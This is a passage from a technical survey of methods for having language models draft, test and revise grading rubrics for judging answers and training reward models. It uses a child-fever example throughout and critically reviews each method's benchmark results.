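This recovers criteria A, B and C of the fever rubric and adds a useful one about baths. It misses the aspirin warning because neither answer mentions aspirin. It could also pick up an irrelevant difference. If the better answer happened to use bullet points, the model might write a criterion that rewards them.

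Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, guard against this with a method called Auto-Rubric. After the model drafts criteria for a pair of answers, a judge uses them to pick the better one. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. In a test with Qwen3-32B, this loop raised accuracy on RewardBench2, a benchmark of choices between answers, from 79.8% to 82.3%.

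Auto-Rubric then merges the criteria from all pairs into one general rubric. It represents the meaning of each criterion as a vector and looks for the set $R$ with the highest *coding rate*:

$$\mathcal{C}(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(\mathbf{I} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\mathbf{E}^\top\mathbf{E}\right),$$

where the columns of $\mathbf{E}$ are the vectors, $|R|$ is the number of criteria and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. The rate grows with the volume that the vectors span. A criterion that repeats another points in nearly the same direction, so it adds almost no volume, and because $|R|$ is in the denominator it can even lower the rate.

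Criteria added after 70 pairs did not raise the rate further. The final rubric, with about 60 criteria under five headings, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench2 from 74.4% to 80.9%. A reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%.

Xie and colleagues' evidence that a small set of criteria governs human preferences is weaker than it looks. Another trained reward model scored 86.5%, and with Qwen3-32B as the judge, an existing hand-written prompt did slightly better than the learned rubric. A rubric for all prompts also has to be general. Criteria about accuracy and clarity will soon start to repeat, while one about dosing by body weight is useless for most questions and unlikely to remain after the criteria are merged.

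### Pooling drafts and raising the difficulty

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, built rubrics for about 110,000 questions in three steps. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, separately draft criteria from the question, a reference answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. One model then merges the drafts. Finally, a model examines two of the highest-scoring answers and adds criteria that distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. For the fever question, it might add that the answer should say the medicine is for the child's comfort and doesn't need to bring the temperature back to normal.

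To test each step, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base with the resulting rubrics as rewards:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's plain draft | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With reference answers and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With pooled drafts | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every step raised scores on both medical benchmarks, but most of the gain came from the plain drafts. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 22.8, and the plain drafts account for 38 of the 43 points gained. The later steps added 1 to 3 points each, and these gains have no error bars.

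Harder criteria keep strong answers from all getting the same score. Even a large model, Qwen3-235B, averages only about 0.6 on these rubrics. But the details that separate two excellent answers might be ones that few users need. Results on HealthBench can't show whether this happened, because its own rubrics may require more than a good doctor would write.

### Retrieving similar rubrics

In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B write criteria for HealthBench questions, with and without physicians' rubrics for the 20 most similar questions as examples. They then compared its criteria with the ones physicians had written for the same questions. The model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria without examples and 41% with them, but with examples more of its criteria repeated each other. These percentages depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match.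 Under a looser threshold, the model with examples missed 2%.

A more reliable test compares answers' scores under the drafted rubric with their scores under the physicians' rubric. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when the model drafted without example rubrics, 0.47 when it saw rubrics from random questions and 0.55 when it saw relevant rubrics found by retrieval.

In one conversation, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do about complications. Without examples, the model wrote sensible but general criteria about warning signs and transfer to a hospital. It left out specific advice from the physicians' rubric, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first.

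The draft also mistakenly penalises good behaviour in all five of its negative criteria, such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment". Its positive weights sum to 17 and its negative weights to −17, so a perfect answer would score 0. Such mistakes probably explain why the average score under these drafts was −0.04, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics. When given retrieved rubrics, the model made this mistake in only one of five negative criteria.

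The physicians' rubric for this question is also flawed. It rewards answers for suggesting light pressure in a prolonged labour but penalises them for suggesting light abdominal pressure. A draft that closely matches an expert rubric may therefore contain the same mistakes.

If no similar rubrics exist, a model can look for documents instead. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent researches the question, and a model then derives criteria from the evidence the agent collected.

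### Building a tree of requirements

A model that writes a list of criteria in one pass can easily produce five about accuracy and none about when to seek help. ARTS-Hybrid, a method described in *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), instead splits "overall response quality" into a few dimensions, then keeps splitting the most important ones until each requirement is narrow enough to check. For the fever question, "safety" might split into "medicines" and "when to seek help", and "medicines" into aspirin, the dose and the time between doses. The requirements that are not split further, at most 16, become the criteria.

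At each split, the model proposes several alternatives. The method first rejects any with criteria that are unclear, irrelevant or redundant. Two judges then apply the rest to six test answers: two strong, two medium and two weak. The method chooses the alternative with the highest value of

$$J = 0.25\,D + 0.30\,A + 0.45\,S - \lambda R.$$

Here $D$ measures how much scores differ between answers, $A$ measures how closely the two judges agree on each verdict, and $S$ measures how similarly they spread out their scores. $R$ is the strongest correlation between any two criteria. It has a small weight $\lambda$ and penalizes alternatives with criteria that always pass and fail together.

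Criteria need a check for relevance as well as a trial on test answers, because a criterion can separate strong answers from weak ones and still have nothing to do with what the user asked. When the researchers chose criteria only by how they behaved on test answers, 18% of the choices were invalid for the task.

The evidence that trees find more of the right criteria is weak. On 1,500 questions with expert rubrics, trees covered 57.4% of the experts' criteria and single lists covered 52.2%, according to one judge. Because a tree takes many calls to the model, Qian and colleagues also generated as many lists as the tree used calls and reported their average coverage, 56.8%. That average should be close to the single-list figure, but it is 4.6 points higher, and the tree beats it by only 0.6 points. On a second judge's scores, the tree was about 2 to 3 points ahead. Merging the lists would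 have been a stronger comparison than averaging their coverage.

The complete method was the most accurate on five of six preference benchmarks, beating the next best by 0.6 to 2.4 points, when GLM-4.7-Flash both wrote the criteria and judged the responses. Simpler criteria, drafted from the question alone, made the judge less accurate than having no rubric on three of the six benchmarks. In another comparison, with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, such criteria lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 41.5%.

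### Training a rubric generator

All of these methods use a model as it is. Developers can also train one to write better rubrics. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected over 5,000 research questions with two reports each. At least three experts chose the better report in each pair. The generator then wrote rubrics for these questions and learned through GRPO from the reward

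$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{judge}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

$R_{\text{pref}}$ is +1 if the rubric gives the higher score to the report the experts preferred and −1 otherwise. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a language model's rating of the rubric, including how comprehensive it seems, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is a penalty of −1 for output that software can't read. On new pairs of reports, the trained generator's rubrics scored the preferred report higher more often than untrained models' rubrics did.

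Choosing between two reports takes much less work than writing a rubric, and the trained generator can write rubrics for new questions without more help from experts. But $R_{\text{pref}}$ depends only on which report the rubric scores higher, so a rubric that rewards length earns +1 whenever the experts preferred the longer report. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a generator for emotional support conversations, partly addresses this problem by adding a reward for weights that match the kinds of support in the preferred answer.

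*GenRubric* (2026) uses no human labels during this training. A model writes several rubrics for the same question, each of which probably covers only some of what matters. A comprehensive rubric should lead to an answer that also does well under the others, so training rewards rubrics that lead to such answers. This brought the scores from models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters closer to those from expert rubrics, including in fields outside the training data. The weakness is that if every sampled rubric omits the aspirin warning, an answer without it can still do well under all of them.

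The choice of reward affects how well a generator's criteria score answers. Dhole and Agichtein also trained a generator with GRPO, but mainly rewarded similarity to the physicians' criteria. The correlation between scores from the generated rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics fell from 0.43 to 0.33. The generator had learned to write criteria that resembled the physicians' but scored answers differently.

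### Accuracy with model-written and human-written rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse judges do with their own criteria than with human ones. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Human annotators wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing the answers. Each judge chose between the answers once with no rubric, once with a rubric it had drafted from the instruction, and once with the human rubric.

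| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |

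The last column is the judge's accuracy with the human rubric minus its accuracy with its own rubric, so the "27%" gap that Zhang and colleagues report is in percentage points. In relative terms, DeepSeek-v3.2 was 47% more accurate with the human rubric than with its own. For GPT-OSS-120B, the paper gives a difference of 27.3, which doesn't match its accuracy figures.

Human evaluators also did badly with model-written criteria. On a sample of 100 pairs, they were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by humans and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. This suggests that the main problem is the criteria, not the judges' ability to apply them.

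The gap is probably smaller for ordinary questions, because the researchers selected difficult pairs. In many of these pairs, the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why several judges without a rubric scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark also tests only criteria drafted from the instruction. It includes prompts named after OpenRubrics and Auto-Rubric, but the judges had no preferred and rejected answers to learn from.

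Models can write much better rubrics when given better inputs. Gunjal and colleagues found that model-written rubrics worked about as well in training as human-written ones when the model could draw on a reference answer. RubricBench's annotators had no reference answer, so people seem better than models at working out what an instruction requires without help.

The seven judges date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer models may draft better criteria. Accuracy with self-written rubrics rises from 46.7% for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest judge, to 60.4% for Gemini-3-Pro. But the gap between accuracy with human rubrics and accuracy with self-written ones is slightly larger for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, also makes better use of the human rubrics.

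### What the drafts leave out

Model-written drafts most often fail when a good answer shouldn't do exactly what the user asked. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user wants code that converts every possible SQL query to another system. The human-written rubric requires the answer to state that this is unrealistic and list the queries it supports. The model-written rubric requires particular software libraries, so it favours an answer that falsely claims to handle every query.

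Another user asks what savings of 120,000 will be worth in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards asking for the rate, but the model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that makes up a rate of 3% scores higher than one that asks.

This problem is most serious for harmful requests, where the right answer is often a refusal. Gemini-3-Flash chose correctly in about 25% to 29% of the safety pairs when it used its own criteria, depending on the drafting method, and in about 90% when it used human criteria. Its own criteria usually led it to prefer the harmful answer, presumably because a refusal contains none of the content they ask for. Viswanathan and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Their checklists did worst on safety in a test of four kinds of preference.

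Across five drafting methods tested in RubricBench, the models recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. The best of the five, CheckEval, starts from broad criteria that people wrote. Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched no human one. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinations", which is too harsh, since annotators can also overlook valid criteria. Qian and colleagues found that 9% to 27% of the criteria in their drafts were valid and relevant but missing from the expert rubric. Still, many of the unmatched criteria in RubricBench are unhelpful. Compared with people, the models wrote more criteria that were irrelevant to the request and more that required exact wording or format.

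A drafted criterion can cover the right topic and still be too vague. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of a missing criterion that leaves a factual error unchecked and a vague one that lets a wrong answer pass. In the fever rubric, "Gives advice about medicine" would be too vague, because an answer that recommends aspirin would meet it.

### Spending more compute on a draft

More computation didn't close the gap between model-written and human-written criteria on RubricBench. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57%. Rounds of self-revision changed accuracy by at most about one point. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per question and 85.3% with eight.

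A model that overlooks the need to refuse when drafting criteria will probably overlook it again in the next draft, so more drafts mainly add criteria similar to those it already had. Tkachenko and colleagues likewise report limited gains from self-critique and from combining drafts, and larger gains from revision that uses outside signals. Pooling drafts did help in *RubricHub*, but only by 1.2 to 1.5 points, and those drafts came from different models.

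### Differences between models' drafts

Different models may miss many of the same things when they write rubrics. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared rubrics by GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3.5 on 200 tasks. The three models' rubrics produced broadly similar scores, and a rubric that people had revised was generally stricter. GPT-5.1's scores were closest to those from the revised rubric, with an average error of 0.115. Its own rubrics varied by about the same amount, 0.120, over five attempts.

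The similar scores suggest that it may matter little which model writes the criteria, but they don't show that the criteria are right. The models' rubrics were all too lenient, so averaging them would not have made them stricter. The reference may also have inherited omissions, because people made it by revising a draft.

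## How a draft rubric is tested and revised

Even careful authors often don't notice that a criterion is missing until they use the rubric to score real answers. Most revision methods therefore start by collecting answers.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who build products with language models as they wrote criteria and graded with them. GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. The participants had up to 40 minutes to set up automatic checks for these outputs with a tool called EvalGen. It suggests criteria, asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad, and then picks, for each criterion, the check that best agrees with those grades.

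The participants kept adding new criteria and reinterpreting old ones as they graded, and several went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Seven of the nine chose criteria before grading anything, and one of them later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. The other two graded first, and one of them found rules that the prompt didn't state. Both still refined their criteria as they graded more outputs.

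People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fix all the criteria in advance, because some depend on the outputs. For example, a doctor writing the fever rubric might not think of the time between doses until an answer says to repeat the medicine every hour.

The study was small, and most participants worked on a task the researchers supplied. Some of the drift may have come from participants getting to know an unfamiliar task, so a doctor who has answered the fever question hundreds of times might drift less.

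In a separate test, human input at the start made the checks more efficient. Using criteria the researchers had chosen, EvalGen caught 73% of the bad product descriptions with four checks, while a fully automatic predecessor caught 49% with nine. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On a medical task, both caught only 33% of the bad outputs, but EvalGen needed three checks instead of five.

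People can't grade outputs for every training prompt, so most of the methods below use answers from models, and often other models' evaluations of those answers, to find flaws in a rubric.

### Splitting, filtering and reweighting

Recursive Rubric Decomposition, or RRD, treats each criterion as a vote on which of two answers is better. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-ended Tasks*, derive a limit on how often the combined vote is wrong. In the simplest case, with $m$ equally weighted and equally informative criteria, the probability of picking the worse answer is at most

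$$\exp\left(-\frac{m\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is how strongly each vote leans toward the better answer, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in each vote and $\rho$ is the correlation between the criteria's errors.

If $m$ criteria have errors with correlation $\rho$, they count as $m/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent criteria. Twenty criteria with independent errors count as 20, but at a correlation of 0.3 they count as only about 3, and adding more can't raise that above about 3.3. So extra criteria help if they tend to favor the better response and don't repeat the mistakes of the others.

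RRD applies this in three steps:

1. A model drafts criteria from the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. RRD discards any new criterion that favours an answer from a weak model (Llama3-8B) over one from a strong model (GPT-4o), and any that largely repeats an existing criterion. It stops after 15 rejections. On average, a rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20.
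3. RRD sets the weights to $\mathbf{w} \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores. If two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both, the first two get a weight of about 0.75 each and the third gets 1.

These weights need no human labels, but they ignore how important each criterion is. In the fever rubric, a criterion about warning signs could end up with the same weight as one about plain language. Shen and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for open-ended tasks, where no single criterion dominates. Two criteria can also be correlated without repeating each other. Answers that give a dose may usually give the time between doses too, but a parent needs both.

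The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the better of two answers. JudgeBench has 350 hard pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. PPE has about 10,200 pairs with human preferences.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Drafted from the prompt | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Drafted from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
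| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Rubrics drafted from the prompt alone made GPT-4o a much worse judge, and on JudgeBench it did worse than guessing. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that add noise. Ties may also have contributed, because the judge prefers an answer only if it scores higher, and two answers can easily meet the same generic criteria.

RRD recovered 30 points on JudgeBench, but 24 of these came from showing the drafting model sample answers. The source of the answers also mattered, as the full method reached only 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, so part of the gain may come from criteria that restate Gemini's solution. PPE gives better evidence for splitting and filtering, because rubrics drafted with sample answers still did worse there than no rubric, and RRD raised accuracy by a further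 6.5 points even with equal weights.

Shen and colleagues also trained small models with these rubrics. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by up to 160% with RRD and by 10% to 20% with other rubrics. These figures are hard to compare because each method measures reward with its own rubrics, and stricter rubrics leave more room to improve. On BiGGen Bench, a separate test, the model's score rose from 77.9% to 82.8% with RRD and to 79.2% with rubrics drafted from sample answers.

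The filter assumes that the stronger model's answer is better. Shen and colleagues warn that this can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and they recommend switching the filter off in such cases. A later test by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, is consistent with this warning. They compared RRD with rubrics that a model drafted directly from the prompt. RRD with equal weights was slightly more accurate on average over nine sets of answer pairs, but on the safety set its accuracy was 80.9%, against 89.9% for the direct drafts. They didn't test the filter separately, so the splitting could also explain the lower accuracy on the safety set.

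### Rubricon's stages

Rubricon turns the comparison between a strong and a weak model into a number. Tkachenko and colleagues collected five answers to each prompt from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much weaker model. GPT-5 mini then judged every answer three times on each criterion. The *strong-weak edge* of a criterion $c$ is

$$e(c) = \frac{1}{|Y_s|}\sum_{y\in Y_s}\bar v(c,y) - \frac{1}{|Y_w|}\sum_{y\in Y_w}\bar v(c,y),$$

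where $Y_s$ and $Y_w$ are the strong and weak models' answers, and $\bar v(c,y)$ is the share of verdicts that say answer $y$ meets the criterion. In other words, it is the strong model's pass rate minus the weak model's. Here is how it works with invented verdicts on the fever question:

| Criterion | Strong model passes | Weak model passes | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names two warning signs | 12 of 15 | 3 of 9 | +0.47 |
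| Advises fluids | 15 of 15 | 9 of 9 | 0 |
| Says to call a doctor before giving any medicine | 6 of 15 | 5 of 9 | −0.16 |

The average edge of this small rubric is 0.10. Rubricon uses the average to choose between drafts and each criterion's edge to decide which criteria to remove.

To test the method, Tkachenko and colleagues had eight other models answer tasks from four benchmarks that include expert rubrics. For each task, they ranked the eight answers twice, once by their scores under the generated rubric and once by their scores under the expert rubric. The table gives the average rank correlation between the two rankings after each stage, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

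| Stage | What happens | Correlation | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A model writes five rubrics from the prompt and the strong model's answers | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Selection | Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Gap fill | A model adds useful criteria from the four other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Prompt coverage | A model lists the prompt's explicit requirements and adds criteria for any that the rubric misses | 0.362 | 24.6 |
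| Negative probing | A model writes a poor answer that meets the rubric, and its defects become criteria | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Completeness probing | A model writes an answer that is meant to be excellent, and its omissions become criteria | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Pruning | Rubricon removes criteria with an edge below −0.10, and ones that a weak or evasive answer could meet | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| Second round | Rubricon repeats the stages from gap fill to pruning | 0.428 | 32.3 |

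Negative probing accounted for more than half of the first round's improvement. In this stage, a model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. A reviewer model, which is given the question and the answer but not the rubric, lists the answer's defects. A final model call turns any defects the rubric misses into new criteria. For the fever question, the poor answer might give the right dose but include instructions to repeat it every hour. The reviewer would probably list this as a defect, and the rubric would gain a criterion on the time between doses.

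Completeness probing works the same way but starts from an answer that is supposed to be good. The stages that only compare the draft with other drafts or the prompt did not raise the average, although they helped on one benchmark.

Pruning matters because criteria added during gap fill can make a rubric worse. In the HealthBench conversation about a friend whose throat swells after eating peanuts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer ranked above Gemini 2.5 Flash's under both the physicians' criteria and the draft Rubricon selected. Gap fill then added a criterion against stating with certainty that the condition is anaphylaxis. Claude's answer stated this with certainty, while Gemini's said it "could be anaphylaxis", so Gemini's moved ahead. Pruning removed the criterion and restored the order. Over all eight answers, the correlation with the physicians' rubric fell from 0.613 to 0.420 after gap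 fill and rose to 0.925 after pruning, a far larger improvement than the average.

Pruning also removed a criterion against reassuring the user that the friend can safely stay at home. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that future answers are unlikely to make such mistakes, and that no rubric can list every possible one. That is reasonable for ranking models but riskier in training, because the policy changes and could start making a mistake that no sample answer contained. Here, other criteria still require the answer to say that the friend needs emergency care.

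Adding more criteria would have achieved much of the same improvement. Merging all five drafts gives a correlation of 0.402, about the same as one round of Rubricon, but the merged rubric has 103 criteria instead of 27. This makes it much more work to apply and almost impossible for an expert to review.

### How good the revised rubrics are

A correlation of 0.428 is modest. Two rankings that correlate this strongly put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For the unrevised drafts, the figure would be about 62%. RRD reached a correlation of 0.393 on the same tasks, and a coding agent with no restrictions on how it wrote the rubric averaged about 0.32.

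Even a perfect rubric might not reach a correlation of 1, because some of the eight models are similar in quality, the judge makes mistakes and the expert rubrics have flaws. Two experts who separately wrote rubrics for the same tasks would also disagree somewhat, so the correlation between their rubrics would be a fairer target. Without that figure, it is hard to say how far Rubricon falls short. Its advantage over the coding agent also nearly disappears on RubricBench, where Rubricon agreed with human preferences 59.8% of the time and the coding agent did so 59.3% of the time, each with a standard error of 1.9 points.

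Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with RRD's, and scored both policies with physicians' rubrics on 500 other prompts. The Rubricon policy scored 0.739 and the RRD policy 0.708, a difference of 0.031 (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.043). Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the judge in both training and evaluation, but rescoring the same answers with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 gave similar differences. The researchers did not train a policy on the physicians' own rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show how much performance is lost by training on generated rubrics instead.

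### Where the strong-weak edge misleads

The edge measures how well a criterion distinguishes two models, which doesn't always reflect how much the criterion matters to a good answer. If both models omit how long to wait between doses, a criterion that requires this information has an edge of 0, the same as a criterion that every answer meets. Rubricon wouldn't prune the criterion for that, but including it would lower a draft's average edge and make Rubricon less likely to select that draft.

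A fault that only the strong model has is worse. If GPT-5.1 tends to write too much and Llama doesn't, a criterion requiring a short answer gets a negative edge, and pruning removes the criterion. The certainty criterion in the peanut example had the same pattern. Removing that one was sensible because the symptoms leave little doubt and the friend needs help at once. For a vague rash, the same kind of criterion might be one of the most important, and the strong model might fail it just as often.

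The edge can also favour irrelevant criteria. If the strong model uses more headings, then a criterion that rewards headings gets a positive edge.

Rubricon uses so few answers that chance can also affect which criteria it keeps. If four of the five strong answers and all three weak ones meet a criterion, the edge is −0.20 and Rubricon prunes the criterion. But a difference of one answer is almost no evidence of which model meets the criterion more often. Taking more samples would solve this problem, though it would cost more and wouldn't help with faults that the models share.

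Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the final rubric. They also had a model compare answers with an expert's reference answer and turn each flaw it found into a criterion. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, so they risked penalising other good answers.

### Attacking the rubric

RubricArmor revises a rubric using poor answers that score well. In each round, an attacker model writes an answer intended to meet every criterion despite a serious defect. The judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate model checks that the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer model agrees that the valid criteria are intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an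 accepted revision.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says it is in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

On nine sets of answer pairs, revision raised the average accuracy of the judge from 70.1% to 77.1%. The best competing method reached 74.0%. Two further experiments suggest why it works:

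| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unrevised draft | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes possible defects but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| Attacker writes an answer but doesn't try to make it bad | 72.8% |
| Full method | 77.1% |

Asking a model to criticise the rubric in the abstract therefore helped little, which agrees with the limited gains from self-critique in the previous section. A deliberately bad answer gives the repair model something specific to fix, and lets the judge check whether the repair worked. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the improvement came from rewording criteria, whereas Rubricon mainly adds them.

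The benefit of revision depends on the model that writes the rubric. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 62.1% to 73.6%. With GLM-5.1, whose first drafts already reached 85.4%, accuracy rose by less than one point.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts and evaluated each on five measures. RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but often by a small margin. One measure is how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to a baseline's, corrected for length. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best alternative. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the best alternative.

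The method depends on models to recognise defects, so if one wrongly flags a good answer as defective, the repair can turn that mistake into a criterion. The attacker also has only a few attempts, while a policy in training writes thousands of answers and may find weaknesses that the attacker missed. Some methods therefore keep revising the rubric during training.

### Comparing different solutions

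An attacker looks for defects on purpose, but ordinary attempts at a task can reveal them too. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, give the example of a user who asks a model to add a "Total" column to one sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric requires a column with that name, correct totals and no changes to other sheets. Three attempts differ as follows:

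| Attempt | Totals | Other sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formulas that update when the data change | Unchanged |
| 2 | The same numbers, pasted as fixed values | Unchanged |
| 3 | Formulas that update when the data change | One header has a new style |

The first two attempts get the same score, although the totals in attempt 2 will be wrong as soon as someone edits the data. The rubric needs a criterion about formulas. Attempt 3 shows that "no changes" is ambiguous, because one judge might count a new style as a change and another might not.

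RubricCraft looks for four kinds of defect in a draft rubric. A criterion may be *unfair* if good attempts fail it. A rubric is *incomplete* if attempts differ in an important respect that no criterion mentions. A criterion is *non-discriminative* if every attempt gets the same verdict, and *non-checkable* if the judge can't find evidence to decide it. A model proposes a repair for each defect and tests the revised rubric on attempts at the same task. A criterion that every attempt meets may still be useful, so the method checks it against the task before removing it. For example, when the task is to edit one sheet of a spreadsheet, leaving the other sheets unchanged is essential even if every attempt does so.

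Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft's rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks, with solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They counted a solution as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells it should have changed matched a reference workbook. RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong solutions, compared with 42.6% for simpler rubrics that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from the task and the original workbook. Of the 190 solutions that the benchmark's checker accepts, RubricCraft's rubrics failed none and the simpler rubrics failed 2.6%.

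But this improvement came from a better drafting prompt and from access to the changes in the reference workbook, which the simpler rubrics lacked. It didn't come from comparing solutions, since the main experiment used only one attempt per task and the rubrics did about as well before any repair as after.

A smaller experiment did compare solutions from all three models. It led to repairs on 29 tasks, including 20 whose rubrics the single attempt had not flagged. AI reviewers examined 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. On 11 of the 19 tasks, they found that the reference workbook was wrong. So disagreement between a rubric and several capable models can reveal a mistake in the material the rubric was based on.

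It can also mean that all the models are wrong. Some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. On the 19 tasks, the share of GPT-6 Astra's "wrong" solutions that passed rose from 11% to 61%. Part of this increase is legitimate, because some reference workbooks were wrong, but part comes from the harmful repairs. Like the strong-weak edge, the method can't detect a fault that every sampled answer shares.

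### Learning from experts' comments

Experts can notice faults that models share, and they often write them down while reviewing other people's work. A supervisor who writes "needs a citation" beside a sentence is applying a criterion, even if no rubric includes it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) recovers the criteria behind such comments.

A model first reads a set of documents with an expert's comments and writes a rubric that might explain the comments. For each criterion, it describes when the criterion applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, with examples. The model then uses the rubric to predict the expert's comments on particular passages. A judge scores each prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the real comment. For every passage, a revising model receives the prediction, the real comment, the judge's reasoning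 and the criteria behind the prediction. It can split a criterion that is too broad, add a missing one or clarify when one applies. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that best predicts comments on a separate set of documents.

For reviews of research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. The first version included criteria for citations and a neutral tone. The final version added criteria against literature reviews that list papers without comparing them and against material in the wrong section, as well as a criterion for praising strengths such as a well-written account of the study's limitations.

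Over nine tasks, the model's average prediction score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the revised one. It averaged 3.97 when given the three most similar past comments instead of a rubric. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first rubric, and revising it added 0.27.

The gains were also smaller on real comments. Only two of the nine tasks used real comments, because few collections of them are public. For the other seven, models generated the comments from existing rubrics, which probably makes the criteria easier to recover.

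| Task | Comments | No rubric | First rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | Real | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays | Real | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Cybersecurity reports | Generated | 1.18 | 7.13 | 7.43 |

On research proposals, the scores varied by 0.3 to 0.6 points between runs, so the improvement there could be chance.

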